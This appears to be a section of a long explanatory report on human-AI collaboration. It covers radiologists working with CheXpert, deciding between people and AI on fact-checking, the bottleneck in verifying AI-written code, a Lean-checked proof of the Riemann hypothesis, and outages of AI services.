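There is often no definitive test for what an X-ray shows, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess all 324 cases, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad types of abnormality, an enlarged or abnormal heart area and cloudy patches in the lungs.

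CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, they moved their own about 18% closer to them and took slightly longer over each patient, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which CheXpert was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that it lacked.

Gains on some cases and losses on others cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when CheXpert gave a probability near zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about and got worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

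Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It works in odds, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Someone who reasons perfectly multiplies their own odds by the strength of any new evidence or, equivalently, adds the logarithms. The researchers estimated the weights that radiologists actually used:

log of final odds = 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log of own odds.

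A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. This is under-reliance, though only 16% of them said they thought the tool was inaccurate.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat CheXpert's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. This helps explain why they sometimes did worse with the AI than without it. Under-reliance alone can't explain that, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

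Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. CheXpert also predicts 30%, entirely because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But a prediction of 30% for a condition that affects 10% of patients multiplies the odds by 3.9 if it is treated as independent evidence. Even if the prediction gets the low weight of 0.26, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 40%.

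Now suppose CheXpert gives 2%, because of something the radiologist missed. The correct probability is about 7%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist would only come down to 23%. The same person can therefore rely too much on the machine when it repeats what they already know, and too little when it adds new information. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities when CheXpert's were between 20% and 60%, whereas a perfect reasoner with the same information would on average have lowered them.

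*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a general theory of when a machine's advice helps or harms. The effect depends on how much of the machine's knowledge the person already has, and on whether they allow for this overlap. The theory suggests that a second opinion is most useful from a machine that looks at something the person hasn't seen.

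### Why one reader could be better than two

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray. Once CheXpert has given its probability, a hospital could accept it, send the X-ray to a radiologist without the probability, or send both. The deferral rules that computer scientists train usually offer only two of these options.

The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis. To weigh false alarms against misses, they used the radiologists' own recommendations, which implied that a false alarm was about half as bad. The machine's share of the work therefore still depended on the radiologists' judgement of how bad each kind of error was.

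For cloudy patches in the lungs, CheXpert should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases. In most of those, they should work without seeing CheXpert's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the most accurate division of cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 per patient.

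Showing radiologists CheXpert's predictions is rarely the best option, because either the radiologist or CheXpert usually does better alone. When CheXpert's predicted probability is near zero, seeing it helps radiologists, but CheXpert alone still does better than they do. Radiologists beat CheXpert when the probability is in the middle of the range, and they do better still without seeing it. Seeing the prediction doesn't save them time either. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, it would be best to have them decide many more cases with the AI, so training might make joint decisions more useful.

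The experiment has limits. It considers one condition at a time, and radiologists who knew they received only the difficult cases might read them differently. The radiologists in the study also lacked long experience with CheXpert, an academic system from 2019. The researchers say it is an open question whether people should also work next to generative AI rather than with it.

### Choosing a design from one curve

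Testing every possible arrangement with paid professionals would be far too expensive. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) propose a shortcut that needs only two measurements: how often the AI gives each probability, and a curve, V(x), showing how often people are right after the AI tells them the probability of a yes answer is x.

The AI's probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If it rates a statement at x and picks the likelier answer, it is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide if that probability is higher than V(x), and a person should decide otherwise. V(x) already includes the effects of laziness, overconfidence and distrust, so the designer doesn't need to know which of them are present.

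They tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the US each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a better chance of a $20 prize for accurate probabilities. They also saw an estimate from GPT-4o, which had no web access. Three points on the resulting curve show the pattern:

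| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI right if it decides | People right if they see the estimate | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

Overall, people should decide when the estimate is between 33% and 69%. The researchers used the curve to predict how well five arrangements would do, and tested all five on about 2,000 new people in September.

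| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest without estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest and see the estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |

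GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who decided every case with its help. Dividing the cases between people and GPT-4o produced a team gain of 1.6 points. Showing people the estimates on their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. As with the X-rays, nearly all the benefit came from giving each case to the right party.

The predictions were good, though they were off by 1.6 points for people working without estimates. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, but the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also a little easier for people.

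The study also addresses Athey and colleagues' concern that a better machine makes people lazy. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. But this lowered their accuracy only slightly, so hiding the estimates to keep people alert would have done more harm than good.

Agarwal and colleagues found a different reason for under-reliance this time. The radiologists had given the AI's evidence too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave it about the right weight but had too much faith in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Evidence that the AI is accurate won't do much to correct under-reliance caused by this kind of overconfidence.

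### What an able machine needs a person for

A more accurate machine leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. If the machine in the first example got 98 answers right instead of 90, and the person could correct one of its two errors, the team would get 99 right with perfect selection. If the person corrected that error but also wrongly overruled two correct answers, the team would get 97.

The fact-checking study suggests that this has already happened for some work. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and recalculated the best arrangement from the same curve. People would still decide a substantial share of the cases, though far fewer than before. The team would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone, and probably worse value once the people were paid. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the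 new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an October test of whether a capable model knows when to involve a person. The model and a person each control a figure in a simple maze, and the team wins when either figure reaches the exit. On each turn, the model can move its own figure or ask the person to move, with or without suggesting a direction. The model gets a description of the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

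The researchers first had four models solve mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Command A+ finished all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B finished 98%, and the older Command R finished 22%. They then varied who started closer to the exit and recorded how often each model's first move was to involve the person:

| Model | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
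| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mostly when doing so would save moves. Command R asked for help fairly often, but its requests depended little on whether the person was well placed to help. How often a model consults people is therefore a poor measure of how well it collaborates, because a model may consult them often just because it can't work out what to do.

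The study measures when models involve people and gives less evidence about how much people add. Command R's team finished 45% of mazes when the person started closer and 17.5% when the model did, while GPT-5.6 Sol's team finished every maze either way. A well-placed person could save GPT-5.6 Sol's team at most two moves. Li and colleagues played the human roles themselves, and only four of them took part, so the results may not apply to other people.

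The division of work in the maze was also nearly the reverse of people supplying the judgement and machines the execution. None of the models ever began by handing the person a move without saying which way to go. They used the person for their position and chose the direction themselves. This is sensible when the partner can see less of the maze, but a fairer test of human judgement would give the person information that the model lacks, such as which of two exits the team would prefer.

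### Systems that were not built for collaboration

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, object that results like the radiology experiment's reflect badly designed tools. (James Manyika works at Google.) They argue that because CheXpert was built to read scans like a radiologist, it could only give an answer for the doctor to accept or reject. Two doctors who disagree can find out why, and may discover that one overlooked something or arrive at a diagnosis neither had considered.

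Autor and Manyika distinguish automation tools, which replace a person's expertise, from collaboration tools, which depend on it. An aircraft's automatic landing system is an automation tool. A head-up display is a collaboration tool because it shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines, they say, have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with the displays than with automatic landing. They argue that a tool designed to automate a whole task, but unable to do so, also works badly as a collaboration tool because it gets in the way of the expert who is still needed.

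They overstate the radiology result a little by writing that the doctors' accuracy declined, when on average it barely changed. But the objection has some support. Hardly any of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the task in advance, and the newer analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts. A radiologist also needed to know that CheXpert's 30% came from the shadow they had already seen, and CheXpert had no way to show this.

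The doctors in Goh's trial, however, could ask GPT-4 anything they liked, and they still scored 16 points lower than it did alone. Being able to converse with the tool wasn't enough. A defender of teaming could reply that a general chatbot isn't designed for diagnosis either, but if any tool that fails to produce a team gain can be dismissed as the wrong tool, the objection can't be tested.

In the fact-checking study, a better way of combining people's answers with GPT-4o's estimates would have added almost nothing. The researchers calculated that an ideal statistical rule for combining them would be 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% from dividing up the cases. A collaborative tool could do better only if the exchange produced something new, such as a fact that neither side would have looked up alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines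 complementarity in a way that allows a team to give an answer neither partner first proposed.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to build two tools on the same current model, one that only gives its answer and one designed for working through a case with an expert. They would randomly assign the same set of cases to experts alone, the model alone, experts with each tool, and a rule that sends each case to either an expert or the model. The experts would first need weeks of practice with feedback, because people rarely work well with an unfamiliar tool at first. If experts with the collaborative tool beat both the model alone and the rule, Autor and Manyika would be right about what the earlier experiments had missed. If they beat only the experts with the other tool, the design would have helped, but a hospital would still do better to have either an expert or the model read each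 scan.

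## How machine work is checked

A hospital that lets a model read some scans alone still has to find out whether the readings are right. Verification means establishing that machine work is correct and fit for its purpose. When people do the checking, the time each check takes doesn't fall as machines produce more.

Suppose a software company releases 20 changes a week, and its reviewers have 20 hours to check them. Coding agents then raise production to 200 changes a week, but the reviewers' hours stay the same. If the reviewers still spend an hour on each change, they leave 180 unchecked every week. If they check all 200, they have only six minutes for each.

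Suppose also that one change in ten has a serious fault, and that an hour's review catches 80% of these faults while six minutes catches 30%.

| | Changes released per week | Review time for each | Serious faults reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 20 | 60 minutes | 0.4 |
| With agents and full reviews | 20 | 60 minutes | 0.4 |
| With agents and quick reviews | 200 | 6 minutes | 14 |

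With quick reviews, output rises tenfold and faults rise 35-fold. But if the agents made serious faults in only 1% of changes, quick reviews would let through 1.4 of them a week, which many companies would accept for ten times the output. How severe the bottleneck is depends on how often the agents are wrong as well as on how much they produce.

Reviewers can also read selectively, for example by spending an hour on each of the 20 riskiest changes and releasing the rest after automated tests. This works only if they can tell which changes are risky. The agent in the online shop made what looked like a routine repair, but the change stored discount codes where customers could edit them.

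### A model in which checking is scarce

Agrawal and colleagues' 2025 model assumes that assessing a finished result is free. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat this assessment as the main limit on what AI can add to the economy. They argue that a person who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

Their model gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it is

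wage × time until mistakes show / checker's experience.

The time it takes to learn whether a result is correct matters because someone is responsible for the result until then. A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than the worker's wage, and it can afford to check the machine's work if checking costs less than a fixed budget.

Suppose the shop pays checkers $50 an hour and will spend up to $500 to check any one piece of work. On an arbitrary scale, an experienced checker scores 5 and a less experienced one scores 2.

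| Work done by the machine | Working hours until mistakes show | Cost to verify, experience 5 | Cost to verify, experience 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the discount codes | 2 | $20 | $50 |
| Redesigning the checkout page | 40 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Setting prices for the year | 2,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Within the budget, the experienced checker can verify the repair and the redesign, while the other checker can verify only the repair. If machines can do all three tasks cheaply, losing the experienced checker reduces the share of automated work the shop can verify from two-thirds to one-third.

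Catalini and colleagues prove that, in this model, growing computing power eventually makes every task cheap enough to automate, while human experience still limits what people can verify. Experience also declines as machines take over routine work, because people build it by doing such work or by practising. Firms may then release work that nobody has verified, and the resulting harm is

share of the machine's work that departs from what people wanted × share that nobody verifies × amount of machine work.

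A firm that pays for only part of this harm will check too little. The paper therefore recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. The core model assumes that people gain no experience from reviewing other people's work or a machine's, though most reviewers would say they learn from it. It also holds the wage fixed. In an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their speed at checking, so more experience makes checking more expensive. Taken literally, the extension implies that losing experience makes checking cheaper, the opposite of the core result.

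The most important assumption is that machine work counts as productive only if people can afford to verify it. Much of the conclusion that verification limits output follows from this assumption. In practice, a correct repair brings in money whether or not anyone has read it, and a company that can undo a bad change within minutes has less need to check it beforehand. Evidence is needed to determine how much value unverified work has.

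### What happened when a company doubled its output

The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

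The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is a gain of about 46%. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

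Reviewing changed along with writing:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company therefore combined the options in the calculation above. It found more reviewers, gave each change less attention, and let more changes through with no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. With half as many reviewers per pull request, the share that drew a comment fell by almost half, about what one would expect if people had no more time for careful reading than before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose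 about ninefold.

Yet the code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the assumption that unverified work is worthless. But these measures miss security weaknesses, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. A fault like the editable discount codes could stay in place for years without anyone reversing the change. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so other firms may find it harder to increase output this much.

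Human review is also patchy in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat its work. Among people the study calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of this group's pull requests had a human review in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than most.

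### When machines check machines

Automated reviewers are cheap, but they may miss the same faults as the machine that wrote the code. Suppose an agent makes a serious fault in 10% of its changes. If an automated reviewer independently misses one fault in ten, 1% of changes are still faulty after review. If it has similar training to the agent and misses seven in ten, 7% are still faulty, even though the company can report that it reviewed every change.

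Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. Their model includes a large penalty for shared errors, but they assume its size instead of estimating it. Using a reviewing model from a different company should help, as Vaccaro and colleagues did when they rechecked their automated meta-analysis. It may not help enough, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. A team can measure the problem by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds, as long as those faults resemble the ones its own agents make.

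### More code, but fewer extra releases

A pull request is still several steps from a product that customers use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before most of these tools existed, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

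The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

| Output | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from interactive agents |
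|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding up all three generations, the researchers report that commits rose by about 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, because the 180% includes autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't. The study didn't estimate the agents' effect on releases because they can't publish a release themselves.

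Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort, the next stage produces

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete. Doubling the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's by 43%. Multiplying it by ten gives a gain of 59%, and even an unlimited supply adds almost nothing beyond that. After five such stages, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, close to the 10% in the table.

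Interactive agents did better than the formula predicts at several later stages, probably because they also help people prepare commits and pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools improve. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages, such as merging and maintenance.

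The drop cannot be attributed to checking alone, because the later stages also include design, testing and deciding what to publish. Counting releases also misses any increase in what each release contains. A developer who used to fix five faults in every monthly release might now fix fifteen, and the number of releases would stay the same.

The app stores give some evidence about whether people want the extra software. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or good ones may be getting lost among them. If good apps are getting lost, the limit is again how much time people have to look at what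 machines have helped to make.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

In science, checking often means running an experiment. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. A bigger backlog can be useful, because a scientist can pick better hypotheses to test from 50 than from five. But someone still has to pick them, and the researchers also report a shift towards safer questions.

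Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If someone saves seven hours before checking, a quarter of that is an hour and 45 minutes, which still leaves a large gain. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users.

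Some of the later stages will be hard to speed up. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Google sells the tools that generate many of these ideas, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

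### Why checkers slacken

People may also check less carefully because the machine is usually right. Suppose checking a refund decision costs $5 in staff time and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the shop $100. Checking is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the shop should stop checking routine decisions. If an uncaught error costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.625%, and the shop should keep checking even at a 1% error rate.

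Slackening is therefore sometimes sensible, but it becomes a problem when people stop paying attention to work the organisation relies on them to check. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications with advice from an AI system. He randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to accept its choice, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI.

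Later evidence is less alarming. In the 2024 fact-checking study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, people also spent much less time on statements when GPT-4o was certain, but their accuracy barely fell. This may be because they saw a probability for each statement and could save their effort for the doubtful ones. Somebody who knows only that a tool is generally good has less information for deciding which answers to check.

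Scientists also seem to be selective about what they check. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the academics followed up on the output, for example by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. That could be because they were more careful with difficult work or because ChatGPT did it worse. The messages also don't show any checking the academics did outside ChatGPT.

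At the software company, the silent approvals look more like overload than misplaced trust. AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. Reviewers who had relaxed because they trusted AI should have commented less. Telling those reviewers to be more vigilant probably wouldn't have helped much, because they needed more time or fewer changes to review.

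None of this later evidence covers the hardest case, where a machine makes one serious error in several thousand decisions and doesn't flag it as uncertain. A reviewer could work for months without finding an error, and a manager couldn't tell from the record whether the reviewer was still paying attention.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can take over some kinds of checking almost completely, and mathematical proof is the clearest example. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) has a real part of one half, except the known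 zeros at the negative even numbers. The function's zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This suggests that Claude did much of the execution and, towards the end, also made some of the choices.

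Lean is a language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need more than 20 years to read it. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. At that pace, a person could read the shorter version in about five weeks.

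People who check a proof this way don't have to trust its authors or follow the argument, but they do have to trust Lean's checking program and make sure the proof doesn't assume its own conclusion. Somebody also has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody had defined the relevant zeros as those with a real part of one half, the statement would have been true by definition, and Lean would have accepted a one-line proof of it. This check needs mathematical judgement, but the statement and its definitions are far shorter than 17 million lines.

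The shop could similarly ask an agent to prove that a discount code never applies twice. A computer could check the proof, but the owner would have to decide whether "twice" covers a customer who returns the first order and buys again, and whether double discounts are worth worrying about.

Catalini and colleagues call work like this easy verification, because checking an answer takes far less effort than understanding how the machine found it. They give protein folding and mathematical proof as examples, but biology is harder to check than that suggests. As Codreanu told Hall, a prediction of what a protein does has to be tested in a laboratory and then in a living system. A computer can check only what people have stated precisely, and nobody can state in advance everything a new drug should not do to a patient.

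### Correct work that nobody understands

A proof can be correct even if its authors don't understand it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The document also sets out experimental rules for the 2027 conference.

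Under the rules for STOC 2027, authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. The committee estimates that the two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), showed 1,665 in November. Without more reviewers, each paper would get about half as much reviewing time.

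The video requirement is the only one of these rules that tests understanding directly, and it is a fairly weak test because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. But the rule reflects the fact that a conference needs more from its authors than correct theorems. Someone who understands a proof can say whether the method would work on another problem, or whether the theorem answers the question people cared about.

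Somebody will eventually have to change even code that passes every test, perhaps because a shop that uses it starts selling in a country with different discount rules. If the agent that wrote the code is unavailable, the job falls to a developer who may never have read it.

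## Who decides whether the machine is available

A team can lose its coding agent through an outage, when something breaks, or a withdrawal, when somebody outside the team decides to take it away. Both reduce availability, the share of time in which the team can use the machine it has organised its work around. An outage usually ends when engineers find the fault, but engineers can't shorten a withdrawal, which lasts until whoever ordered it changes their mind.

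| Who decides | What the team loses | A recent case | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Access, through a technical failure | A faulty update at OpenAI in July 2026 | 85 minutes, in two parts |
| The supplier | Some of its use, through prices, limits, retirement of a model or choice of customers | Anthropic's lower limits at peak hours | Until 6 May 2026 |
| The supplier | A model it was expecting | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out about two months later |
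| A government | A model it was already using | The US order on Claude Fable 5 | 19 days |
| A safeguard that the supplier has set | The stronger model's answer to one request | Fable 5 requests that go to Claude Opus 4.8 | One request |

### How often AI services fail

On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI disrupted an internal service needed for login. Some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's developer platform got errors for 51 minutes, and again for 34 minutes later that morning (OpenAI, 2026). The models themselves may have been working normally.

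Users see much the same error message whichever part of a service fails. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) divides a service into the product on the screen, the supplier's systems for logging in and allocating capacity, the cloud companies' computers, and the systems that direct internet traffic to them. A fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, led to more than 315,000 problem reports in the US on 20 October 2025, and such faults can interrupt AI services that rent the same computers.

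The most quoted figures on AI outages come from Ookla, a network-testing company that runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) explains that Ookla used US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and counted the days on which a service had more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

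The 51 are service-days, so a day on which two services fail counts twice. Claude accounted for 39 of them, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

Claude's share is hard to interpret because it had almost no reports in early 2025, when far fewer people used it. Suppose a service's median over the whole period is 200 reports a day, and a day counts as a disruption if it brings more than 2,000. If the number of users grows 15-fold towards the end of the period, an ordinary day brings 3,000 reports and counts as a disruption, even though nobody's experience has got worse. ChatGPT has a much higher median, so only a very large failure counts. It had four of the five largest days in the data, including one with about 68,000 reports, but its typical day brought fewer reports in April 2026 than a year earlier. The rise from 6 to 51 is good evidence that more people now notice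 when Claude fails, but it does little to show that AI services in general have become less reliable.

Suppliers also publish their own availability figures. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected them on 4 September 2026 for the previous 90 days:

| Service | Availability | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 8 hours |
| OpenAI's developer platform | 99.94% | 1 hour |
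| Codex | 100% | None |
| Claude website and app | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude developer platform | 99.5% | 11 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12 hours |

Claude's developer platform had been less available in the spring. Uptime Institute (2026) puts its availability at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of downtime, and calls that substandard for business software.

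OpenAI reports that some users had errors on 25 July and again on 3 September, so the figure for Codex can't mean that everyone could always use it. Both suppliers average over all their customers and models, so a failure that stops one team for a morning may barely change the published figure.

### When several suppliers fail at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed within a few hours of each other. The times below for Claude and ChatGPT come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which reproduce the suppliers' status notices. The start time of Grok's outage comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

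| Service | First notice (UTC) | End (UTC) | Supplier's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 | 16:55 | "A routing error" |

By these times, all three had problems at once for 78 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, counts 93 minutes by dating the start of ChatGPT's failure to 14:43, 15 minutes before the first notice. Both figures overstate how long some users were affected. Anthropic reported at 15:25 that every Claude model except Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had recovered, so someone who used Claude Fable 5.1 and kept ChatGPT as a backup had neither for 27 minutes, according to the status notices.

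Google's Gemini may have had a milder problem. Downdetector received about 500 reports, and *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) mentions outside monitoring that detected a short rise in failures. Google, however, posted no incident.

The outages may not have had a single cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to partners who rent its computers, without naming them. Anthropic had announced in May that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, so a shared cause for those two is plausible. But Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from several other companies, and it hasn't said which of them failed. ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different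 explanation. Some coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern US, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history.

Whether failures share a cause matters a great deal to anyone who pays for a second supplier. Suppose the online shop subscribes to two coding agents, each of which is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, which is 53 minutes a year. If half of each agent's downtime comes from something that stops both, such as a cloud company they both rent from, they are down together about 0.5% of the time. With d as each agent's downtime and s as the share of it that has a common cause, the time both are down is roughly

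s × d + ((1 − s) × d)².

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time both agents are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

Even a 10% share makes joint failure about 11 times as common as it would be with independent suppliers, but the second subscription still prevents almost nine-tenths of the time the shop would otherwise lose. With a 50% share, it prevents only half.

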